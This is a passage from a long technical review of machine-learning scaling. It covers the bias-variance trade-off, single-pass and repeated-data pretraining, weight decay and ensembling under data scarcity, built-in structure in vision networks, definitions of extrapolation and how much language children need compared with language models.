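*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that whichever resource is the bottleneck, model size or data, follows resolution-limited scaling, while the other follows variance-limited scaling. These two kinds of scaling are not successive stages of training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers the resolution-limited picture more accurate for language models because developers keep increasing both model size and data.

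The measured exponents agree with that view. They lie between 0.28 and 0.37, far below the 1 that variance-limited scaling predicts, so the data term seems to reflect detail the model has not learned more than random variation in its predictions. The match is loose because the derivation of the resolution-limited rate assumes a smooth, noiseless target and a model that fits its training data exactly. Neither assumption holds for a model trained on most of its text only once.

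### One pass through the data

Pretraining usually goes through most of the text only once, and several researchers have argued that this makes overfitting almost impossible. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) made an early version of the argument, observing that drawing examples without repeats from a huge dataset is practically the same as drawing them from the underlying distribution.

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared training on repeated data with training on fresh data. In the "Real World", a network trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs. In the "Ideal World", the same network trained for the same number of steps, but every step used new images, five million in all. CIFAR-10 is far too small for this, so they generated six million similar images with a diffusion model and labelled them with an accurate classifier.

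The two versions ended with similar test errors, although one had seen 100 times as many different images. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the errors were often within 3% of each other. The errors stayed close until the Real World network had nearly fitted its training set, after which only the Ideal World network could keep improving. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network's test error depends largely on how fast it learns from an endless supply of new examples.

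The experiment covers only image classification, mostly with synthetic images. It is relevant to language models mainly because their pretraining already takes place in something close to the Ideal World. The gap between test and training error then largely stops mattering, and the important question is how quickly the loss falls as the model trains on new tokens.

*Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) gives the mathematical reason. Suppose that after a certain phrase, the next token is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A model that trains repeatedly on one stored case ending in "yes" gets its lowest training loss by giving "yes" a probability of 100%. If every case is new, cases ending in "yes" raise that probability and cases ending in "no" lower it, and the updates average to zero only when it is 60%. On average, each step then lowers the loss on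 the true distribution, which is the test loss.

The argument requires each new batch to be independent of the model's current weights. This fails on a second pass through the data, because the weights already depend on the batch. In practice, the condition holds only approximately. Hoffmann and colleagues use training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss, but training their model, Chinchilla, involved 3.4 passes through its Wikipedia text and 1.24 through its largest web collection.

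A learner can still have variance when its training and test losses are equal. Suppose a learner estimates the probability of "yes", which is actually 0.6, as the fraction of "yes" cases it has seen so far. It predicts each new case before adding it to the estimate, so its training loss, measured on incoming cases, equals its test loss at every stage. After 100 cases, the variance of the estimate is still 0.6 × 0.4/100, or 0.0024. Two learners with different samples would typically disagree by about seven percentage points, and only more cases would bring them closer together.

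The scaling law gives a rough ceiling on the variance. In Hägele and colleagues' decomposition of cross-entropy, bias and variance are both non-negative, so the variance cannot exceed the loss above *E*. For a model with 70 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens, that excess is about 0.11 with the corrected constants and 0.15 with the published ones. But the ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of *E*, and the two fits' estimates differ by 0.13, which is more than either fit's data term at 30 trillion tokens.

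A model can also have a low average loss and still make large errors on rare cases. If one token in a million comes from a particular type of problem, adding 5 to the loss on every such token raises the average by only 0.000005. A model's answers to unusual questions could therefore vary a lot from one training set to another while its overall loss hardly changed.

The loss does not measure how a model behaves on inputs that never occur in training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer on strings in which a run of *a*'s precedes an equal number of *b*'s. When they gave it openings that break this order, such as "abaa", it still made the two counts equal 43.7% of the time. Two other models, which had received extra helpful or harmful training, reached the same minimal test loss but had very different success rates. Even unlimited text from the same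 distribution would not have distinguished the three models.

### Learning after pretraining

The one-pass argument and the scaling law both describe pretraining, but the models people use have also gone through further stages of training. The best known is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, usually many times, and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This works especially well when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests.

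DeepSeek used this method extensively. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company made separate copies of the pretrained model for areas such as mathematics, coding and acting as an agent. It trained each copy first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning, using rewards suited to the area. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker AMD, describes a similar sequence that ends in reinforcement learning. SourceForge's software listing *Olmo 3* reports that the model's starting dataset had about 9 trillion tokens and that a later stage used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

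Reinforcement learning differs from the setting of 1992 because the learner produces much of its own training data. More computing power allows more attempts, although somebody still has to provide the problems and a way to check the answers. If a model becomes good at mathematics this way, that is evidence against the claim that networks cannot learn hard tasks, but weaker evidence that a large enough sample of text would have taught the same skill.

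Even the pretraining corpus is no longer simply a sample of what people have written. The second stage of Qwen3's pretraining used a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text than the first. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training material includes synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and examples of office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. If an earlier model learned a skill by reinforcement learning, its successor may learn part of that skill by training on text the earlier model generated.

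Measuring how much each stage contributes would require giving a model the same tests before and after reinforcement learning. The headline scores in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* don't allow this comparison because the pretrained model's average of 76.7 and the final model's 73.2 come from different sets of tests.

Chinchilla is a cleaner test of what a network can learn from text alone, because Hoffmann and colleagues evaluated it after pretraining only. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gives 25%. No one had designed the network for these subjects or trained it on a labelled set for each. It answered 92% of the questions on US foreign policy correctly, but only 32% of those on high school mathematics. So 1.4 trillion tokens were enough for a general-purpose network to learn some demanding tasks from text, but its score in high school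 mathematics was still close to chance. Current models solve much harder mathematics, but their developers have also changed the corpus and added reinforcement learning, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to more text.

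## Training large models on a fixed, small amount of text

Developers of large language models have mostly had fresh text to train on, so the models' success may mean either that large networks have escaped the bias-variance trade-off or only that they have had enough data to keep their variance low. Experiments that hold the text fixed while increasing model size and computing power can distinguish between these explanations. With too little text, enlarging a language model at the usual settings eventually makes it worse. Stronger regularisation and averaging reverse this effect, but most of the error caused by the shortage of text remains.

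### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough to train on and allows for several passes through it. If trends continue, the paper projects that training sets will be as large as this stock around 2028.

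DeepSeek's larger model has already trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of that stock. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples each year. If developers kept the ratio of tokens to weights constant, they would need twice as much text each year to use four times the computing power. At that rate, 33 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in a little over three years.

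Once new text runs out, extra computing power can only go into larger models or repeated passes over the same text. The argument that a single pass makes overfitting almost impossible then no longer applies.

### Going through the same text again

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff's group trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for one epoch.

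The group's formula for the value of repetition says that *U* tokens, repeated *R* more times after the first pass, are worth this many fresh tokens:

*U* × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15)))

Repeating the corpus three times after the first pass helps a model as much as adding new text 2.7 times the size of the corpus. Fifteen repeats help as much as adding 9.5 times its size, and no number of repeats helps more than adding 15 times its size.

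In this formula, repeating data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. In the experiments, however, the loss of some models, such as those trained for 44 epochs, rose midway through training. Muennighoff's group expected suitable regularisation to prevent this rise, so they left it out of the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the missing penalty for repeating text. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times the number of weights, divided by the number of unique tokens, so a larger model overfits sooner on the same text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found the same pattern. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion.

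This is close to what Geman and colleagues predicted, that a more flexible model is more sensitive to its particular training set. But the penalty also depends on the training settings. It shrank by about 70% when Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0.

### Stronger weight decay for larger models

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. They began with a standard recipe, which keeps weight decay at 0.1 and tunes only the step size and the number of epochs. Too many epochs or too many weights raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss with this recipe was 3.75.

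When every model trained for the same four epochs, training loss fell steadily with size while loss on new text rose, which is overfitting. The largest model's shape complicates the comparison, because it had only 16 layers while the next largest had 24.

Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best setting rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay, step size and epochs all tuned separately for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew and closely followed a simple formula, where *N* is the number of weights in billions:

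loss = 3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

The largest model had seven weights for every training token, whereas Chinchilla had one weight for every 20 tokens. The result agrees with the theory of linear models, in which the best ridge penalty removes the peak in test error. But the result depends on careful tuning. When the group tuned weight decay only on the smallest model and reused that value, the larger models no longer improved steadily.

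Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained on 100 million tokens and used formulas fitted to small runs to set weight decay and step size for large ones. With a single model, the loss fell at first but eventually rose as computing power increased. They suggest the cause may be that the formulas were extrapolated to model sizes and epoch counts far beyond those of the small runs, so the result is weak evidence that regularisation itself fails. With ensembles, the loss fell steadily to below 3.20, compared with a best of 3.35 under an earlier recipe.

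### What averaging removes

Weight decay lowers variance but adds some bias, while averaging the predictions of several models lowers variance without adding bias. Kim and colleagues trained separate models with 300 million weights each on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions by the rule that Hägele and colleagues use for cross-entropy. Averaging three models gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more models were added, the loss approached 3.34.

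The loss above that limit shrank roughly as 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of models. This suggests that the excess is variance, which averaging reduces at the same rate under squared error.

Cross-entropy behaves similarly. With this averaging rule, an unlimited ensemble lowers the loss by exactly the variance in Hägele and colleagues' decomposition. For a finite ensemble, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) derive the 1/*K* rule as an approximation in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*.

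Loss scores alone don't show how large this variance is. When Kim's group retrained the 300-million-weight model with different random starts and data orders, the standard deviation of its loss was only 0.008. Yet averaging their outputs could lower the loss by 0.23, because the models made different errors even though they were almost equally good overall.

The best models for an ensemble turned out to be worse on their own. Halving the weight decay and doubling the number of epochs gave these results:

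| Settings for each 300-million-weight model | Loss of one model | Limit of averaging | Removed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a single model | 3.57 | 3.34 | 0.23 |
| Best for an ensemble | 3.71 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

This is the bias-variance trade-off in a language model. The looser settings nearly double the variance but reduce the rest of the loss by 0.07, so they raise the total loss of a single model and lower that of a large ensemble. With these settings, the 1/*K* rule predicts a loss of about 3.325 for eight models, close to the measured 3.32.

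Yang, Miao and Bordelon propose an explanation for why ensembles can be trained for more epochs. In a simplified mathematical model of repeated training, they prove that the variance between models keeps growing late in training, while the error that the models share stays bounded. Averaging the models removes most of this variance. In their experiments with 10 million to 100 million tokens, the loss of single language models was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs, and averaging delayed and reduced the rise that followed. The average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than that of a single model twice as wide, with the same training compute.

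Kim's models shared one corpus and differed only in their starting weights and the order in which they went through the text, so these results don't measure the variance in the 1992 dilemma, which comes from the choice of training data. Changing either the weights or the order alone gave most of the benefit of averaging. The loss that remains after averaging includes both the bias and the variance due to the corpus. Measuring that variance would require training models on separate samples of 200 million tokens, which the web could easily supply.

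### How far computing power can replace text

Kim's group then combined the two methods by increasing both the number of models in the ensemble and the size of each model. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 and that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. The best ensemble they trained had five models with 1.4 billion weights each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match its loss.

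This saving is useful but small compared with the models' shortage of text. The group repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and estimated that the loss would level off between 1.89 and 1.96 with unlimited text. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe's loss is about 1.8 above that level, and the combined recipe's loss would still be about 1.25 above it with infinite computing power. Regularisation and averaging therefore remove roughly a third of the excess loss.

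They also barely change the rate of learning from new text. In all three recipes, the excess loss falls as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24, so halving the loss takes about 18 to 20 times as much text. Geman and colleagues were right that when data are scarce, a general-purpose learner still has a large error even if its size and settings are well chosen.

A small model can keep most of the benefit of averaging. Kim and colleagues showed this with distillation, in which a new model learns from the output of existing ones. Eight models generated text, and a new model with 300 million weights trained on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part real text. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary model of that size. So 300 million weights were enough to represent a much better predictor than ordinary training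 on the same real text had found.

Even a single model helped as a teacher. A new model of the same size, trained on a mix of real text and the teacher's output, reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with the teacher's 3.71. Training on the generated text alone gave a loss of 4.07, worse than the teacher's.

### Why scarce text costs large models more

The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so a given increase in text should help models of every size equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion weights and corpora of 100 million to 400 million tokens. They tuned weight decay, step size and the number of epochs for each of the 20 combinations.

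The difference in loss between the smallest and largest corpus grew with model size, because a large model can learn more from additional text than a small one can. This differs from the overfitting under the standard recipe, since with tuned weight decay a larger model still did better on 100 million tokens.

No formula that simply adds the two terms can express this. Xu and colleagues propose one that combines them inside a power, where *U* is the number of unique tokens and the other letters are fitted constants:

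loss = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*r* + *B*/*U*^(*r*/(1+*a*)))^(*a*/*r*)

When one term inside the brackets is much larger than the other, it determines most of the result, so increasing the plentiful resource hardly helps. When fitted only to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, this formula predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

The fitted formula is a much less convincing guide to very large corpora. It gives a loss of 0.31 for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, while Kim's group estimated about 1.9 using text from the same web collection. Both formulas describe the small experiments well, so those experiments cannot show what happens with trillions of tokens.

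Xu's group also confirmed how much weight decay matters. For a model with 257 million weights trained on 100 million tokens, strong weight decay cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. This means the model assigned the correct next token a probability nearly 60% higher, on geometric average.

Stronger weight decay also removed most of the advantage of diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay in both, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The comparison is slightly unfair to the diffusion model, because its figure is an upper bound on its true loss.

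Masking tokens still helps a little. Xu's group trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked, to make them rely less on memorised details. This lowered the largest model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with 200 million to 400 million tokens, the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares related ways of altering text between passes.

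### From 400 million tokens to 33 trillion

DeepSeek's corpus is about 80,000 times as large as the largest one in Xu's experiments. But corpus size may matter less than the number of weights per unique token and the number of repeats. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition closely follows the product of the two. That product is 49 for Kim's largest model, which went through its text eight times. It would be about 0.05 if DeepSeek's larger model, with 1.6 trillion weights, went through its 33 trillion tokens a second time. Chai and Xiong's formula then predicts an extra loss of less than 0.001 bits per byte of text, too small to measure in their experiments. The formula is based on models with at most 361 million weights, but the predicted loss is small enough to leave a wide margin for error.

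Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when an ensemble becomes a better use of computing power than a single model. The threshold is about 14,000 × *U*^1.9 arithmetic operations, where *U* is the number of tokens in the training text. For 100 million tokens that is 2 × 10^19 operations, a small training run. For 33 trillion tokens it is about 7 × 10^29, or roughly 70,000 times what DeepSeek's larger model needed by the usual estimate. Even if computing power grew fourfold every year, reaching that threshold would take about eight years. The rule may be badly off at this scale, which is far beyond the data it is based on. Still, it suggests that the largest models are limited much more by computing power than by overfitting, and that they perform well partly because they have so much text for their size.

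Researchers disagree about how much repetition will help once fresh text runs out. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used models with up to 600 million weights and up to 30 billion fresh tokens. They found that the total value of repeated text levels off, and sooner for larger models. By their formula, at 20 tokens per weight, unlimited repeats are worth about four fresh copies of the corpus to a model with 600 million weights, but only 0.6 of a copy to one with 70 billion. But in Chai and Xiong's experiments, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, and model size made little difference. Chai and Xiong argue that working backwards from a fitted formula, as Qin and colleagues do, magnifies small errors.

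The 8.7-billion-weight model from 2023 is a larger test than either group ran. Qin's formula predicts that its four passes would raise the loss by about 2% compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, but the measured increase was 0.5%. The two studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but it favours the more optimistic view of the first few repeats.

Some developers already face a shortage of training text. Muennighoff's group notes that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian comes to roughly 100 million tokens, the same scale as these experiments.

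Kim and colleagues also tested a specialised subject. They trained eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, which was already pretrained, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeating the text several times. Averaged together, the eight copies scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens with previously published settings scored 39.2%. Strong weight decay, which had helped so much in training from scratch, made no useful difference here.

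## Built-in structure compared with more data

Geman and colleagues held that designers must build the important structure into a machine, because no realistic training set would teach it. Their evidence was an experiment in which a better way of comparing images helped more than replacing nearest neighbours with a neural network. Later groups varied both built-in structure and the amount of training data, and found that in image recognition, structure designed for images gave a clear advantage on small training sets but none on the largest. The view that data can replace structure is harder to apply to children, who learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

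### Elastic matching on handwritten digits

For this experiment, Geman and colleagues reused their handwritten digits without adding noise to the pixels. They compared a neural network with two nearest-neighbour methods that differed only in how they measured the distance between two images. One method counted the pixels that were different in the two images. The other, called elastic matching, measured how much one image had to be deformed to match the other. Shifting a whole digit added nothing to this distance, and a small distortion, such as a stroke at a slightly different angle, added little.

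Elastic matching clearly beat both the pixel count and the network. The group found the same advantage in further tests with other classifiers, including networks that received preprocessed images.

Counting the pixels that differ between two images is a poor way to compare shapes. If a vertical stroke ten pixels tall and one pixel wide moves one pixel to the right, the new image differs from the old one in 20 pixels. A blank image differs from the old one in only ten, so by this measure the stroke is closer to a blank image than to its own shifted copy. A classifier that relies on this measure can recognise a digit reliably only if the training set contains an example of it in almost the same position.

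This dependence on position produces variance. Suppose digits can sit in nine positions, and a training set of 200 has 20 examples of each digit. Any given digit has a 9% chance of never appearing in a given position, so eight or nine of the 90 combinations are missing from a typical training set. Different training sets have different gaps, which lead to different mistakes. Elastic matching treats the nine positions as one, so all 20 examples of a digit help wherever it appears.

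A method that ignores shifts can't tell a comma from an apostrophe, but for digits that bias is harmless.

The experiment is good evidence that the right structure helps with 200 examples, but much weaker evidence that the structure has to be built in, because the group did not test whether a network trained on far more examples could learn to ignore shifts.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

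Convolutional networks have a similar built-in assumption about shifts. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small patch of the image, and all the units use the same weights. A layer that passes a 3-by-3 filter over a 16-by-16 image produces 196 outputs from nine weights. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have 50,176 weights, and it would have to learn to detect a stroke separately in each position.

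In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested how much this structure matters when data are plentiful. They changed a standard text transformer as little as possible. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treats each patch as a token. It can combine information from any of the patches, starting in the first layer. At the start of training, it has no information about which patches are adjacent.

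The group pretrained these networks on labelled image collections of three sizes, then trained them briefly on ImageNet and measured their accuracy there. With 1.3 million pretraining images, vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks, and the larger transformers did worse than the smaller ones. With 14 million images, the two sizes of transformer performed about equally well. The larger transformers showed their full advantage and overtook the convolutional networks only with 303 million images.

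A second experiment trained models on random subsets of the largest collection, with the same settings throughout. A small vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both trained on 9 million images, but better when they trained on 90 million or more, so the extra data had made up for the transformer's lack of built-in structure. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal.

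The reversal is what one would expect from the 1992 argument if convolution is a useful but imperfect bias. Building convolution into a network makes it less sensitive to its training set, which matters most when the set is small. With enough data the variance is low anyway, and the restriction may start to increase error. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that transformers overfitted more on the smaller sets, but they did not measure bias and variance separately.

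Their best transformers also seemed to need less computing power. One reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network pretrained on the same images, and used about 7% as much computing power. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed a quarter to a half as much computing power to reach the same accuracy.

That advantage may be partly due to comparisons with older convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a purely convolutional network combining a number of known design improvements could compete with leading vision transformers. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained convolutional networks with the amounts of data and computing power that had previously gone to transformers. They pretrained a family of networks called NFNets on about 4 billion labelled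 images and compared the largest with published transformers.

| Network | Type | Pretraining cost (core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final stage of training raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The comparison is inexact, because the compute figures are estimates for one type of chip, which NFNets were optimised for, and the transformers had pretrained on a slightly smaller collection of about 3 billion images. But the differences in accuracy are so small that neither design has a convincing lead.

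Smith and colleagues conclude that data and computing power matter most, provided the network is sensibly designed, by which they mean that it can express enough functions and that training signals pass through it without vanishing or exploding. These requirements apply to any network, not only to those that process images. With billions of images, convolution appears neither necessary nor harmful. Geman's group was therefore right that a well-chosen bias can be harmless, but in this case designing it was not the same as solving the problem.

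### Networks that know nothing about images

A vision transformer still treats an image as a set of patches. A plain network of the 1992 kind receives one long list of pixel values, and would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) asked how much such networks improve with scale. They added a few modern techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but no convolutions or patches.

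The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Altered images are training images that the group randomly flipped, cropped or blended with one another. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no pretraining, original images | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| Plain, no pretraining, altered images | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Plain, pretrained on 12 million original images | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
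| Plain, pretrained on 12 million altered images | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-18, no pretraining, altered images | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

Doubling the number of blocks of layers in the pretrained network raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.2%, above the ResNet-18. Geman and colleagues had dismissed this design as inadequate for hard perceptual tasks. The comparison is uneven because the pretrained network was trained on 12 million more images, but the purpose was to test whether data could replace built-in structure, and data largely did so on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

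On ImageNet, however, even the larger network reached only 43.3% accuracy. Bachmann and colleagues suspected that it had trouble with objects away from the centre of the picture, so they averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. Accuracy rose to 51.5%, which supports their explanation but is still far below the ResNet-18's accuracy. The plain networks also used images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, while the ResNet-18 used full-resolution images.

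The altered images complicate the case against built-in structure. On CIFAR-10, a plain network pretrained on 12 million unaltered images did worse than one trained only on altered versions of the small CIFAR-10 training set. Cropping a picture at random and keeping its label teaches the network that an object stays the same when it moves. Elastic matching had supplied the same knowledge through its distance measure. With cropping, somebody who knew about images still supplied that knowledge, but through the training data instead of the design.

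Because these networks have less built-in structure, a larger share of any added computing power should also go toward training on more examples. With 100 times as much computing power, the best plain network would have about 5 times as many weights and train on 20 times as many images. For transformers that process text, Hoffmann and colleagues had found that the number of weights and the amount of training data should each grow about tenfold.

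Its data requirements are nevertheless modest. When the amount of data limited performance, the part of the CIFAR-100 error that more data can remove fell roughly as the number of pretraining images to the power −0.35, so halving it takes about 7 times as many images. That factor is similar to the one for text. Even allowing for the help from altered images, it is far below what a learner relying on smoothness alone would need.

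### What transformers still have built in

Dosovitskiy and colleagues list the image-specific structure that remains in the network. The network receives each image as small square patches, so pixels in the same patch are grouped from the start. The designers use the two-dimensional layout at only one other point, when they adapt a trained network to higher-resolution images. Some of the network's layers also apply the same weights to every patch.

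The model learns the rest during training. Each patch position has its own list of adjustable numbers, and after training these lists are similar for positions that are near each other or in the same row or column. Some parts of the early layers learn to combine information only from nearby patches, much as a convolution does, while others draw on most of the image even in the first layer.

The group also tried building some of this knowledge into the network. Giving it two-dimensional positions brought no significant gain over letting it learn the layout. Putting a convolutional network in front of the transformer helped small models slightly, but the benefit disappeared in larger ones.

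Transformers that process text have comparable built-in structure. The designers divide the text into tokens, the same weights apply at every position, and the network can relate any token to any earlier one. This structure includes no rules of grammar or facts about the world. It resembles the general assumption in Schmidt-Hieber's theory, that a complicated function is made of simpler reusable parts, more than the task-specific biases that Geman's group expected designers to supply. So the evidence from images supports a weak version of the 1992 claim, that a learner needs some structure, and counts against the strong version, that someone has to work out the right structure for each hard task.

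### Two definitions of extrapolation

In 2020, a group of neuroscientists challenged the 1992 claim that interesting tasks require extrapolation. They accepted that networks extrapolate badly, but argued that if the world is sampled densely and widely enough, almost every new case falls among familiar ones, so extrapolation is largely unnecessary.

The neuroscientists illustrated the point with a sine curve, as Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had. A network trained on 10,000 points between −5 and 5 predicted new points in that range almost perfectly and failed outside it. They then widened the range to between −15 and 15 and replaced the outer parts of the curve with an arbitrary wandering line. With 30,000 training points, the same network predicted well over the whole range. A model restricted to a sine wave would have predicted the outer parts wrongly.

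Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, appear to contradict this. They count a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this definition and reported finding no existing one in the machine learning literature.

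In many dimensions, almost no new points fall inside the convex hull of the training points. A 1988 theorem shows that when points are spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball, a new point will probably fall outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points. For 256 dimensions, the number of pixels in the 1992 digits, this threshold is more than 10^36 points.

Results for real images are similar. Balestriero and colleagues kept a random selection of the 512 numbers that a trained ResNet-18 computes for each image. With ten numbers, at least 90% of test images from each of three collections lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share fell to 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. Since networks classify such images well, the group concludes that being outside the hull is little indication of whether a prediction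 will be right.

The two groups use the word differently. Suppose the training inputs are 360 points spaced evenly around a circle. A new point on the circle, halfway between two of them, lies just outside the hull, because the hull's edges are straight lines between neighbouring training points. Predicting its label is therefore extrapolation by the convex-hull definition. But its distance from the nearest training point is less than 1% of the circle's radius, so in the neuroscientists' sense it is an easy case of interpolation. Adding more training points around the circle makes the prediction even easier, but any new point on the circle still lies outside the hull.

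*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images in its classification tasks lie outside the convex hull of the training images, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

The 1992 argument was about coverage, so the neuroscientists' sense is the relevant one, and the hull result does not defend that argument. But the neuroscientists' answer depends on what counts as close. No collection of photographs densely covers the space of possible pixel values, and two pictures of the same thing can be far apart in pixels, as the stroke in the digit example shows. Dense sampling helps only if the network measures distance so that similar things are near each other.

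Networks can learn such a measure. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, reduces the 145,200 pixel values in a picture of a face to 128 numbers. Training brings these numbers closer together for pictures of the same person and moves them further apart for pictures of different people. One version trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people recognised new pictures almost perfectly. FaceNet is a convolutional network, so part of its structure was built in, but no one designed its measure of facial similarity the way Geman's group designed elastic matching.

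### How much language children need

The last remaining argument for built-in structure is that children learn quickly, which Geman and colleagues cited to support their position. A fair test of this argument compares everything a child has heard with everything a model was trained on.

A child hears several million words a year. At five million a year, a ten-year-old has heard 50 million words. DeepSeek's larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 660,000 times as many. *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. These ratios exaggerate how much more efficiently the child learns, because the model can write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law, and no ten-year-old can do all of these things.

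The BabyLM competition allows a fairer test by restricting language models to roughly the amount of language a child might hear, with limits of 100 million or 10 million words in its main tracks. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most effective entries changed the model's architecture or training method. The winners included a diffusion language model, a model that sends different inputs through different parts of its network, and one that learned through interaction and rewards. Many other teams tried presenting the text in a planned order, as a school curriculum does. Differences in computing power did not fully explain performance, so some of the gains came from better methods. Design still matters when text is scarce, as it did for networks trained on a million images.

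Models of this size learn a good deal of grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested entries from the previous year on constructions, which are patterns with a meaning of their own, such as "the more, the merrier". The models learned a variety of constructions, including some that look the same as ordinary phrases.

Models trained on 10 million to 100 million tokens of child-oriented text learned only part of the link between a question word and the gap it fills. They often failed to extend it to new constructions or to respect the limits on where the gap can be. English speakers, for example, accept "What did you eat?" but not "What did you eat bread and?", even though few have ever been taught the difference.

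The way adults talk to children does not seem to explain how children learn grammar from so little data. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on such speech with models trained on Wikipedia. Child-directed speech gave no consistent advantage across English, French and German, two training methods and three sets of grammar tests.

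Another explanation is that children receive far more data than a word count suggests, because they also see, hear and touch things. The neuroscientists who favour dense sampling regard this input as vast and rich. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the blogger Gwern (2024) replies that most of it is repetitive and predictable, so its volume means little. Gwern adds that people who are blind or deaf from an early age often have normal reasoning ability, which would be strange if intelligence depended on the quantity of sensory data.

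### Does evolution count as training?

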